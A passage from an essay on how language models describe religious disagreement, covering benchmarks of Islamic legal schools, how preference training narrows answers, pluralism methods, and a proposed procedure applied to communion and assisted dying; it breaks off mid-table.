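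Muslim jurists don't accept an opinion as legitimate disagreement if it contradicts a clear text or an established consensus, and they sometimes dispute which opinions do. The status of schools outside the four Sunni ones is less settled. In July 2005, however, the scholars who endorsed the Amman Message, a Jordanian statement from 2004, recognised eight schools, including two Shia ones.

### Can a model give one school's ruling?

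Since the schools have published their rulings in detail, researchers can check a model's answers against them. Atif and colleagues took 120 questions, mostly about worship, from a standard encyclopedia of Islamic law. They asked six models to answer each question according to each of the four schools, in English and in Arabic. The resulting benchmark, FiqhQA, has 960 questions with reference answers. The table shows how often three of the models gave a fully correct answer. Fanar was developed in Qatar with a focus on Arabic.

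| School | GPT-4o, English | Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | Fanar, English | GPT-4o, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 56% | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Hanbali | 49% | 42% | 35% | 28% |
| Shafi'i | 41% | 36% | 42% | 29% |
| Maliki | 37% | 34% | 35% | 26% |

In English, GPT-4o was much more reliable on Hanafi law than on Maliki law. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because more Hanafi material is online. But they also say they knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several errors in its reference answers. Errors may remain in the other schools' reference answers, so some correct Maliki rulings may have been marked wrong. The gap was much smaller in Arabic, where GPT-4o did worse on every school.

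The scoring also discouraged comparison between schools. An answer could drop from fully to partly correct if it added relevant information that the question hadn't asked for. A model that gave the Maliki ruling and mentioned that Hanafis disagree might have lost marks, even though many readers would want to know about the disagreement.

Newer models have done better on a different test, IslamicMMLU. Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 89% of its 3,200 multiple-choice questions on Islamic law. When a question named a particular school, models still sometimes chose another school's ruling. Multiple choice is easier than writing an answer, because the correct ruling is among the options.

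*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) requires written answers and covers seven schools, adding the Zahiri school and two Shia schools, the Twelver and the Zaydi. GPT-5 did best of nine models, with 68% of its answers correct, but 21% of its answers contained invented or false material. Models were often better at explaining the reason for a ruling than at listing its exact conditions. GPT-5, for instance, was right about 78% of the time on reasons and 47% on conditions. An answer can therefore explain a school's reasoning convincingly and still get the conditions of the ruling wrong.

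The researchers also asked 51 questions that each contained a false assumption. In one, they called *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, a Hanafi book, a major Maliki work and asked what was typically Maliki about its organisation. A model that accepts this assumption will describe Hanafi legal writing as Maliki, and a reader who made the same mistake is unlikely to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged more than 90% of the false assumptions, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted most of them.

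IslamicLegalBench provides little evidence of how well models compare schools. Only five of its 718 questions test this skill, and the example the researchers give contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf, who both belong to the Hanafi school.

### Knowing when not to answer

A model can reply "I don't know" when it can't identify a school's ruling. Atif and colleagues tested this on a tenth of their questions, using a prompt that told models to give that reply if they had the slightest doubt and threatened them with jail.

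In English, GPT-4o did not follow the instruction and answered every question, about 45% of them incorrectly. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the questions and got only about 1% wrong. With a stricter warning, Fanar declined 84% of the questions in Arabic but only 4% in English, where more than half of its answers were wrong.

Atif and colleagues report these results by model and language but not by school, so we can't tell whether models decline more often on Maliki law, where GPT-4o made more mistakes. A breakdown by school wouldn't show much, though, because there are only twelve questions per school in each language.

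Leading models in IslamicLegalBench declined fewer than 4% of questions, though they got about a third at least partly wrong. But declining too often causes a different problem. If a model answered for the Hanafi school and declined for the other three, each decision might be reasonable, but the reader would see only the Hanafi view.

### The school a model chooses by default

People often ask what Islam teaches without naming a school. To see which school a model then follows, Abdelaal and colleagues wrote 800 questions with four possible answers, each the ruling of a different school. One question is about a woman who wants to marry without a guardian. The models had to choose one answer without seeing the schools' names. A model with no preference should choose each school about 25% of the time.

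Gemini 3 Flash split its answers almost evenly among the schools. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and models specialising in Arabic chose the Hanafi answer 32–33% of the time. The researchers suggest that Hanafi law predominates in training data from the Gulf. That explanation is doubtful, since Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali, and the Maliki school is influential in the Emirates and Kuwait.

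The published statistics also appear inconsistent. The researchers report that only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a significant preference after they corrected for testing 26 models. Its chi-squared, which grows as the choices move away from an even split, was 16.06. But if GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer for 35.6% of 800 questions, its chi-squared must be at least 47.9, which is far more significant. Unless the calculation left out most of GPT-5.1's answers, one of the published figures must be wrong. The test shows that models can differ in their default school, but its results for particular models need checking.

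Sometimes two or more of the four answers state the same position. In the marriage question, three of them say the marriage is invalid, in slightly different words. A model that follows the majority of schools has to pick one of these three, and its choice may depend more on the wording than on any preference for a school.

An even split is not obviously the right target either. The Hanafi school has the most followers, so a model that matched the world's Sunni population would choose it more often than the others. And a balanced model could still give each user one school's ruling without saying that the others disagree. If a Maliki woman asked whether she could marry without a guardian, the model might say yes, which is the Hanafi answer. Abdelaal and colleagues point out this danger. Their test can't show whether the models would mention the other schools in a written answer, because it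 let them reply only with a letter.

Other benchmarks accept only one answer. *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Islamic finance and bases 2,000 of its questions on fatwas, which are scholars' answers to questions about Islamic law, published on official websites in seven Arab countries. The correct answer is the one given in the original fatwa. The researchers acknowledge that interpretations vary between jurisdictions and that the benchmark is not meant to decide between schools. A model that gives another school's valid ruling may still lose marks. Training models to do well on such tests could teach them to prefer whichever school issued the fatwa.

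### What is missing for Christian churches

The tests that include Christians are much less detailed. AllFaith counts any reference to religion, so it cannot distinguish a Catholic answer from a Baptist one. The Gospel Coalition's test measured whether models steered users towards or away from Christianity, not whether they could describe what different churches teach.

Israelsen and colleagues included several Christian groups, but took the categories "evangelical Protestant" and "mainline Protestant" from an American survey. These categories split traditions that grouping by doctrine would keep together. For example, the Missouri Synod, a Lutheran church, counts as evangelical, while the largest American Lutheran church counts as mainline. The researchers left out Eastern Orthodoxy so that Christian groups would not dominate the comparisons. Their results therefore don't show how models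 treat Orthodox Christians, or whether models treat Lutherans differently from Baptists.

A Christian version of FiqhQA would help fill the gap. Researchers could ask what happens when a church baptises a baby and check the answers against Orthodox, Catholic, Lutheran and Reformed teaching. They could also ask why Baptists do not baptise babies. Such a test would catch errors that a general question about infant baptism misses. For example, Orthodox churches normally anoint babies with holy oil and give them communion straight after baptism, while most Catholics receive confirmation and first communion years later. A model that described "the Catholic and Orthodox view" in one sentence would probably leave out this difference.

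The 800 questions about default schools would be harder to adapt. Sunni jurists can accept all four options as legitimate rulings, even when they prefer their own, but many Baptists do not accept infant baptism as baptism. Researchers could still find out which church's teaching a model gives when nobody names a church, but they would have to describe each option as what a church teaches, without calling it correct.

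## How training narrows answers, and what has been tried against it

A model can train on the whole *Catechism* and centuries of Baptist sermons and still give a generic answer about baptism. Views can get lost because the training text rarely mentions them, or because developers pool the judgements of raters who want different things. The last stage of training can then make the model almost certain to give the answer that a modest majority of those raters preferred.

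### Rare views in the training text

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied what a model writes about cultures that its training text seldom mentions. They had OLMo-7B, an open model with searchable training text, complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures probably eats or wears. Then they looked for training documents linking each food or garment to the culture. Such documents explained 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments.

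For rarely mentioned cultures, the model often defaulted to generic clothing, such as a T-shirt, or to clothing from a better-known culture, such as kimonos for Koreans. Describing infant baptism as an early "decision for Christ" is a similar mistake.

Frequency seems to matter for opinions too. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three open models. Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions had a correlation of 0.88 with those in the text. A correlation over eight issues cannot prove that the text caused the models' positions, but most of the models already showed the pattern before any training on human preferences.

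Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that predicting the next word itself favours common patterns. But a model that had learned the frequencies perfectly, and chose its words in proportion, would reproduce a view found in 2% of documents about 2% of the time. Real models learn rare material less well, though, and even with a perfect model, someone who asked only once would probably not see the 2% view.

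The imbalance may also grow. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that rare viewpoints disappear first when developers train models on text from earlier models. They cite an estimate that AI had generated roughly 30% of the internet by 2025, but accept that the effect may be milder in practice than in small experiments.

The training text probably explains only part of the narrowing. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Dominant religious and caste groups appeared far out of proportion to their share of the population, and asking for "a different" story helped only sometimes. The researchers call this a winner-take-all pattern and think it is more lopsided than the training text is likely to be. They could not check this directly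 because OpenAI has not published the text.

Israelsen and colleagues also suspect that later training matters, because different companies' models treated the same religion differently in the conversion study. But this is only a hint, since the models' initial training text also differs between companies.

### One score for all raters

Suppose 100 people compare two answers about baptism. Answer A is generic, and answer B sets out Baptist and Catholic teaching separately. Of the 80 people who belong to neither church, 66 prefer A because it is shorter and easier to read. Of the 20 Baptists and Catholics, 16 prefer B. In total, 70 people prefer A.

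The reward model learns to score answers from such comparisons, so it will give A the higher score. That score does not show that most of the Baptists and Catholics preferred B.

Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one dataset of comparisons, as Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. Developers therefore have a reason to pool raters' judgements, since pooling reduces the error, but it also treats a Baptist's objection to an answer as if it were error.

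Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found signs of this problem. They had 25 people rate each of a set of answers to open-ended questions. Reward models matched the human ratings less well when the raters disagreed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality.

### How 70% becomes 99.98%

Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers. The usual method can make the model favor the majority's preferred answer much more strongly than the raters did as a group.

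Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns preferences into scores. If a share *p* of raters prefers A to B, the difference between the two scores is:

*R*(A) − *R*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For *p* = 0.7, this is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

If developers rewarded high scores alone, the best strategy would be to give answer A every time. They therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model departs from its original probabilities. The weight of this penalty is called β. Write π₀ for the original probabilities and π for the new ones. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to the other gains nothing, so:

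*R*(A) − β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) = *R*(B) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B))

Rearranging this and putting in the score difference gives the new odds:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a full derivation of the general result. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, only the last term matters. With β = 1, the new odds are 7 to 3, the same as among the raters. With β = 0.1, they are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. The table shows how often the model would give answer A.

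| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a weight between 0.01 and 0.1.

The calculation assumes only two possible answers, a reward model that has learned the raters' split exactly, and training that continues until it reaches the best trade-off. Developers can stop training earlier, which weakens the effect. They may also rescale the scores, which is equivalent to changing β.

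The assumption of equal starting odds matters most. Suppose the original model gave answer B 99 times as often as A. With β = 1, the trained model would give A only about 2% of the time, although 70% of raters prefer A. With β = 0.1, it would give A about 98% of the time. A weight of 1 therefore preserves the raters' split only if the original model gave both answers equally often. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that such equal odds are rare. When they compared pairs of answers from two models, the original odds were often extremely uneven, perhaps partly because the answers differed in length.

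Removing the penalty would reduce diversity further, even though Slocum and colleagues blame it for the loss, because even a 51% majority would then win every time. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers accuracy on the training tasks.

Raising the weight is not a reliable solution either. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a weight of 0.3 kept a small model's solutions to a planning task varied and at least as accurate as a rival method's. On a maths task, however, the model solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for the rival method.

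The calculation applies to whole answers, however many views each contains. If 70% of raters had preferred answer B, the same training would make the model set out Baptist and Catholic teaching separately almost every time. Training can therefore make answers more alike while increasing the number of views in each one.

### How alike the answers are

The evidence on variety between answers is mixed. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 leading models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. The researchers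 called the effect an "Artificial Hivemind".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two responses to the same request will look alike even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. They found that 20–32% of such pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so topic and format do not fully explain the effect. Neither study compared the models with people, many of whom might also describe time as a river.

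When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of responses used the river. The rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Since the models already produce these alternatives, the researchers argue that better prompts can bring out more variety without retraining. Their own prompts did so, though they do not settle whether the hivemind is real.

A metaphor about time is also very different from a disputed doctrine. On OvertonBench, the pooled answers of eight models represented many more groups than any single model's answers did, so different models represented different groups on contested questions. Asking a second model may therefore help, but a user would have to know that the first answer had left something out.

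Narrowed answers can be a more serious problem when a model speaks for a group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied four models with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. They argue that models misportray groups and also flatten them, making their members' opinions seem less varied than they are. They also warn that asking a model to answer as a member of a group can make the identity seem to determine what the person thinks.

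Religious traditions, unlike demographic groups, have official teaching. A model can reasonably give one answer about what Catholic teaching is, but not about what Catholics think of it, because Catholics disagree among themselves.

### Several views in one longer answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, make the best case that training narrows answers less than it seems to. They compared Llama 2 7B before and after its training as a helpful assistant, using 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 broader ones. On the controversial questions, the trained model's responses were about twice as similar to each other, and their average length rose from 37 words to 412.

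Much of the variety that had disappeared between responses now appeared within the longer responses. The original model usually answered yes or no, while the trained model usually presented both sides. What the trained model left out was mostly unhelpful, such as irrelevant computer code. In the terms used earlier, training had reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism.

This helps someone who asks about baptism once and needs the main positions together. But the study doesn't rule out serious omissions. An answer can present both sides of a yes-or-no question and still leave out Lutherans, who baptise infants and also insist on faith. GPT-4 judged whether the missing material was helpful, and it might undervalue a rare view for the same reasons that the trained model dropped it. The trained model could also have mentioned both sides in a sentence that neither would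 accept.

Later studies suggest that the longer answers are far from complete. The best model on OvertonBench represented only about two in five groups, although the test did not include untrained models for comparison. In their review, Sourati and colleagues accept that a model can express more perspectives than one person, but say it is unclear whether these match the range in a real population. Lake and colleagues are probably right that training gathers views together, but how many it gathers depends on what developers reward.

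### Training and steering models to include more

Slocum and colleagues tried to correct the mathematics directly by splitting the penalty in two, so that developers can increase the variety of answers without changing how closely the model follows its original behavior. If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer, the right setting would keep a 70% majority at 70%. In practice, their method worked best somewhere between the usual setting and this one, because the quality of the answers began to fall beyond that point.

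Xiao and colleagues replaced most of the penalty with a reward for variety. On their own measure, this reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model by 29% for one model and 41% for another. Both methods aim at distributional pluralism, so they would do little for a reader who asks a single question, and seven in ten people who asked about baptism would still get answer A.

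Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, instead reward a model for including several views in one answer. Their model first lists the perspectives, each with a name and an explanation, then summarises them for the reader. A program compares the list with a reference set of perspectives and counts each one only once. An answer can earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding duplicates and 0.2 for its format. Without the reward for avoiding duplicates, the answers kept getting longer, but their coverage did not improve.

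On the researchers' own test, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 out of 100 with this training and 21.0 without it. When the untrained model was told to give several perspectives, it scored 27.3. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the same instruction. On an automated version of OvertonBench, the trained model had a smaller lead over the instruction alone (0.428 compared with 0.337) and scored slightly below GPT-5.4 (0.441).

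These are real gains in coverage, but the method doesn't check whether the perspectives are valid. The model isn't penalized for inventing a perspective unless it duplicates another one. The reference perspectives are also partly artificial, since a language model wrote them and people then reviewed them.

In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues trained six smaller models on texts with different perspectives to represent different communities. Each generates a comment on the user's question, and a main model combines the comments. The Joint Declaration was built in a similar way, with separate accounts from each side. Developers could add a model trained on Baptist confessions or Hanafi law. But the main model writes the final summary and can merge the accounts again.

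In Fu and colleagues' test, this method scored 39.2, the same as GPT-5.4 with an instruction to give several perspectives. In a test on health questions, it covered fewer values than the main model did alone for six of the seven models tried. With ChatGPT as the main model, coverage fell from 26.7% to 18.1%. Researchers promoting a rival method ran both tests, so the results may understate how well this one can work.

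The health test comes from *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method that does not need separate community models. The method starts from a list of 31 values, including tradition, honour, karma and fairness. For each question, a program picks the six most relevant values. A language model writes a comment for each one, while the method adds a set of numbers to the model's internal calculations to push the text towards that value. A main model then summarises the comments.

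VISPA raised coverage on the health questions by 4 to 16 percentage points over the unmodified models. A simpler method, which asks one model to play several roles, did better than VISPA with two of the seven models. On more general questions, its coverage was 30.0%, close to VISPA's 30.3%.

Covering a range of values is a poor substitute for representing traditions. Baptists and Catholics both value tradition and spirituality, but their disagreement over baptism is mostly about what God does and what Christ commanded. An answer could cover all 31 values and still not explain why a Baptist church would baptise a former Catholic.

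### A machine that drafts joint statements

The Habermas Machine is the closest machine counterpart to an ecumenical commission. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It is used with small groups who disagree about a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age.

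Each participant first writes an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election and shows the group the statements that do best. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts revised versions for them to judge.

The study's 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Group members' opinions also tended to be closer together after the process.

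Minority critiques measurably changed the wording. A comparison of the texts showed that the revised statements took up points from dissenting participants. But support for the majority's position also rose during the process, so someone could see their objection reflected in the final text and still find that more of the group now disagreed with them.

Critics object that the participants never talk to each other and only send opinions to a machine, which returns a text. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, thought people should reach agreement by giving one another reasons and answering them. The system also does not check facts, so a group can endorse a statement that rests on a mistake.

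The more important limitation for a report on disagreement is that the system searches for a statement the whole group will endorse, which favours the kind of ambiguous wording that critics found in the Joint Declaration. The final statement includes neither paragraphs in which each side explains how it understands the text nor a verdict on whether the remaining difference matters.

As in Scriptural Reasoning, the participants speak only for themselves. Still, the round of critiques would help check a description. A model could draft an account of Baptist teaching, and Baptists could say what was wrong with it before anyone compared it with Catholic teaching.

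### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also publish instructions for how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares the model's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people across deep divisions. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself.

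Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to make the strongest case for a view in terms that its holders would recognise and endorse, which is close to the standard for a good explication. The constitution warns against flattening the world's diversity, and Anthropic adds that balance should not excuse vagueness where the evidence is clear.

OpenAI gives similar instructions in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec. It tells its models to describe significant views fairly and to present the strongest version of each. The models should give more attention to views with more support and better evidence, and avoid false balance. On moral questions, they should usually explain the relevant context without taking a stance, except when the question involves violations of fundamental human rights.

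The generic answer about baptism would meet the requirement for neutrality in both documents, but it would fail Anthropic's test of recognisable terms and OpenAI's requirement to give the strongest version of each view. Under OpenAI's rule on attention, a model might reasonably leave out a small tradition such as the Quakers, while Anthropic's warning against flattening gives a model more reason to mention them.

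Neither company asks its models to explain how deep a difference is. A model could follow either set of instructions carefully, present Baptist and Catholic teaching in words that both groups would accept, and never mention that many Baptist churches would baptise a Catholic who wanted to join.

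## Writing an answer that states agreement, difference and depth

A language model that has to describe other people's disagreements could follow much of the method that churches used to write agreed statements for bishops and synods. The procedure below comes from the dialogue documents and from what their critics found missing. No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure on a model.

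1. Decide whether traditions disagree about the question or whether evidence settles it.
2. Name the parties finely enough that their members would recognise themselves.
3. State the common ground that every party would accept, and check that it is not empty.
4. Give each party's explication, with the concern behind it and what the party does not mean to deny.
5. State which claims still cannot all be true.
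6. Say how deep the difference runs, and who judges it so.
7. Name dissent within each party, and say what the answer leaves out.

Steps 3 and 4 come from the format the Lutheran World Federation and the Catholic Church used in 1999, a joint confession followed by each side's own account. Step 5 follows the later Finnish dialogue, in which Lutherans and Catholics checked separately whether their old differences still made their positions incompatible. Step 6 follows the Leuenberg signatories, who stated explicitly which differences did not divide them. Step 7 corrects an omission, since most agreed texts never mention the members who rejected them.

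The first two steps matter more for a model than for church delegates. Delegates know whom they represent, and they meet only over questions they already know are disputed. A model gets all kinds of questions, often from people who don't say which church they belong to.

A statement of common ground can be empty in two ways. It may be so vague that it rules out no one's view, as with "communion is meaningful". Or the parties may use its main word in different senses, which was the Vatican's complaint about "opposition to God". *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) addresses the second problem with a prompt that tells a model to look for moments when two people used similar language but may have meant different things, and then to ask a question that would reveal any difference. A model describing churches cannot question them, but it can look for the answer in their catechisms and confessions.

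Some other methods produce only a statement of common ground. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to write a new "bridging statement" of two to four sentences, based on 100 statements from people with different views. A bridging statement may suit a group that needs one text to vote on, but a reader who wants to understand the disagreement also needs the separate accounts it replaces.

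### Do bread and wine become Christ's body?

A generic answer to this question might be:

> Some Christians believe that the bread and wine of communion become the body and blood of Christ, while others see them as symbols. All agree that Christ is present in a special way and that sharing the meal brings believers together.

Lutherans and Reformed Christians fit neither "some" nor "others". The last clause is also unfortunate, because the division between churches is easiest to see at communion.

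Laboratory evidence will not settle this disagreement between traditions, because even Catholics, who make the strongest claim about a change, do not say that a chemist would find one.

**Step 2.** "Protestants" would be too coarse a name, since Luther and Zwingli already disagreed about this in 1529. The answer can begin by naming five parties:

> Churches disagree about this. Catholics, Orthodox, Lutherans, Reformed Christians and Baptists have different answers, so there is no single Protestant view.

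**Step 3.** "Christ is present in a special way" fails the check for emptiness. A Catholic would take it to mean that Christ's body is on the altar, and a Baptist that Christ is with the congregation, as he is whenever Christians meet. The replacement is more modest:

> All five trace the meal to the Last Supper, when Jesus called the bread his body and told his disciples to do the same in memory of him. They all remember his death when they eat it. None of them teaches that the bread normally changes in taste or chemical make-up.

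The last sentence is the most useful because it rules out something that many readers assume Catholics believe. The word "normally" allows for the miracles that some Catholics report.

**Step 4.** Each party now gets its own account:

> Catholics believe that the bread and wine become Christ's body and blood, and that only the appearance of bread and wine remains. They want to take Jesus at his word ("This is my body"), but they do not deny that people need faith to benefit from communion. Orthodox Christians also believe that the bread and wine become Christ's body and blood, and they ask God to make the change through the Holy Spirit. Many consider the change a mystery and prefer not to define how it happens, but they do not deny that it is real. Lutherans believe that the bread is Christ's body and also remains bread. They want to trust Jesus' words without a theory of how they come true.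 They reject the Catholic explanation but do not deny that everyone who takes communion receives Christ's body. Reformed Christians believe that Christ's body is in heaven, not in the bread, and that the Holy Spirit unites believers with him as they eat. They want to protect the belief that Christ still has a real human body, which cannot be in many places at once, but they do not deny that believers truly receive him. Many Baptists regard the bread and wine as symbols. They want people to rely on Christ's death itself, not on a ceremony, but they do not deny that Christ is with his people when they gather.

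Each denial answers a suspicion that another party has held. Protestants have accused Catholics of treating communion as something like magic, and Lutherans have accused the Reformed of offering only a sign. The denials must also be true, so a model should look for each one in the party's own texts. For example, the Heidelberg Catechism, which many Reformed churches use, includes almost exactly this question, and its answer is no. It also teaches that believers share in Christ's body and blood through the Holy Spirit.

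**Step 5.** Five parties form ten pairs, and ten comparisons would be tedious to read. Three questions are enough to tell all five apart.

| Party | Is it still bread? | Does a believer receive Christ's body? | Does an unbeliever receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Orthodox | Many prefer not to define this | Yes | Yes |
| Lutheran | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reformed | Yes | Yes, through the Holy Spirit | No |
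| Many Baptists | Yes | No, the bread is a symbol of it | No |

The answer needs only the sharpest contradictions:

> These answers cannot all be true. Catholics believe the bread is no longer bread, while Lutherans believe it still is. Catholics, Lutherans and the Orthodox believe that even an unbeliever who takes communion receives Christ's body. Reformed Christians and Baptists deny this.

**Step 6.** In *Religious Disagreement in Analytic Theology*, Vainio defines religious disagreement to include incompatible views about a claim's importance as well as its truth. The parties here disagree about both, so the answer should not call the difference "major" or "minor" in its own voice. Vainio also describes a shared Eucharist as the way the church's unity becomes visible. Whether two churches take communion together is therefore good evidence of how serious they consider their differences,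 although they may have several reasons for staying apart.

> The churches disagree about how serious this difference is. Catholics and Orthodox rarely treat it as a reason for their division. Many Lutheran and Reformed churches in Europe share communion despite it, but the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod considers it too serious to do so. The Catholic Church does not normally give communion to Protestants, partly because of this question and partly because it does not recognise their ordinations. Many Baptist churches welcome any believer to communion.

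A writer can easily adopt one party's ranking of a doctrine without noticing. Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, classes the Eucharist as "secondary doctrine" in FMG-BENCH, a test of how models answer Christians' questions. Chao acknowledges that this ranking is Protestant, and that Catholics and Orthodox consider the sacraments part of what makes the church a church. The scoring partly allows for this, since a model loses marks for presenting Catholic dogma as a private opinion. But the label stays the same, and a model that repeated it to a Catholic would be presenting a Protestant judgement as fact.

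**Step 7.** The answer ends with what it has simplified:

> Members do not always believe what their church teaches. Many American Catholics tell pollsters that the bread and wine are symbols, and some Baptists hold a view close to the Reformed one. This answer leaves out Anglicans and Methodists, as well as Quakers and the Salvation Army, who do not hold communion services. It also leaves out the dispute over whether the Mass is a sacrifice.

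The dissent among Baptists comes partly from the Baptist confession of 1689, which teaches that believers spiritually feed on Christ in the Lord's Supper. A model trained only on modern Baptist writing could easily miss this.

### A question without a shared scripture

Lutherans and Catholics could both appeal to the Bible, but people who disagree about assisted dying may have no text or authority in common. Suppose a student asks whether it is wrong for a doctor to prescribe a lethal drug to a dying patient who requests it.

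Supporters usually say "assisted dying", while many opponents say "assisted suicide", so an answer should mention both terms. Step 1 also divides the question, because evidence can show who asks for these drugs and how well safeguards work, but not whether it is wrong to end a life on request. It is also useful to ask whether opponents differ over facts, forecasts, mechanisms, terminology or values. These categories come from *Why They Disagree* (2025), which uses language models to extract the reasoning in public debates about AI risk.

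"Religious" and "secular" would be poor names for the parties. Some Christians support assisted dying, and many disability-rights campaigners oppose it for reasons that have nothing to do with God. Steps 3 and 4 might produce this:

> Catholics, many secular liberals and many disability-rights campaigners agree that dying patients may refuse burdensome treatment and may take strong pain relief even if it could shorten their lives. Catholics believe that intentionally ending an innocent life is always wrong, because life is a gift from God, but they do not believe that doctors must prolong life at any cost. Many secular liberals believe that people have a right to decide how their own lives end, though they do not deny that the law should protect patients from pressure. Many disability-rights campaigners fear that people will choose to die because they lack support, but they do not deny that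 disabled people can make their own decisions.

The common ground is worth stating because many people mistakenly think that Catholics want doctors to keep patients alive as long as possible. But it is less useful for interpreting the parties' views than the joint confession on justification was. Lutherans and Catholics confessed a shared belief, which limited what their separate explanations could mean. Here the parties share some practical judgements but reach them for different reasons, so a reader cannot use the common statement to interpret what each party says next.

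The Catholic and liberal positions contradict each other on principle. The disability-rights objection rests partly on a prediction, so better support might change some campaigners' minds. An answer that only listed the three views would leave out this difference.

Step 6 is the hardest to transfer. There is no communion to share or withhold, so a model has to look for another sign of how deep the disagreement is, such as what each party could accept in law. The Catholic Church opposes legalisation and tells its members not to take part. Many liberals would let doctors refuse to take part but would not let their refusal restrict what other patients may do. Allowing doctors to opt out narrows the conflict without ending it. The Catholic Church can also state its position officially, but nobody can do so for secular liberals, so a model describing their views can only write "many" or name particular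 organisations.

### How to find out whether it works

The most direct test is to ask adherents whether they recognise their view. Researchers could use the OvertonBench question about how far an answer represents a person's perspective, but recruit people by tradition and ask each of them about the paragraph on their own tradition. They would need well-informed members as well as ordinary ones, because a Catholic who thinks the Eucharistic bread is a symbol may reject an accurate account of Catholic teaching.

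Coverage and validity should also be high. On a lenient reading, the generic answer about communion covers three of the five views (Catholic, Orthodox and Baptist), and the rewritten one covers all five. But if the list also included Anglicans, Methodists and Quakers, the rewritten answer would cover only five of eight. Someone other than the answer's writer should therefore draw up the list. The denials need the closest checking for validity, because a model could invent a reassuring denial that the party never made.

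Grading how an answer describes the depth of a difference requires experts from each side, but they don't have to agree on how serious the difference is. A Missouri Synod theologian and a pastor from a Leuenberg church would give different verdicts, but both could accept an answer that reports each verdict correctly. The answer fails on depth if either expert says it misstates their own church's position.

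Existing Christian benchmarks do not go this far. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026), by Nicholas Skytland and colleagues, leaves out sacramental theology and other topics on which Christians have no wide consensus, so it cannot test an answer about communion.

FMG-BENCH comes closer. It counts "tradition-flattening" as a failure and gives a vague consensus about the Eucharist as one example. Chao wants a good comparative answer to state where Christians broadly agree, where they differ and why, without presenting the model's own voice as the neutral Christian position. In one of the benchmark's 120 scenarios, a user from a family of mixed denominations asks how to compare infant baptism and believers' baptism without caricaturing either.

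Fourteen models answered under four conditions: no special instructions; general guidance on matters such as evidence and when to recommend human help; that guidance plus a user's preferences; and all of this plus an instruction to bring out real disagreement among Christians. The scores are out of 100.

| Type of question | No instructions | General guidance | Plus user's preferences | Plus comparison |
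|---|---|---|---|---|
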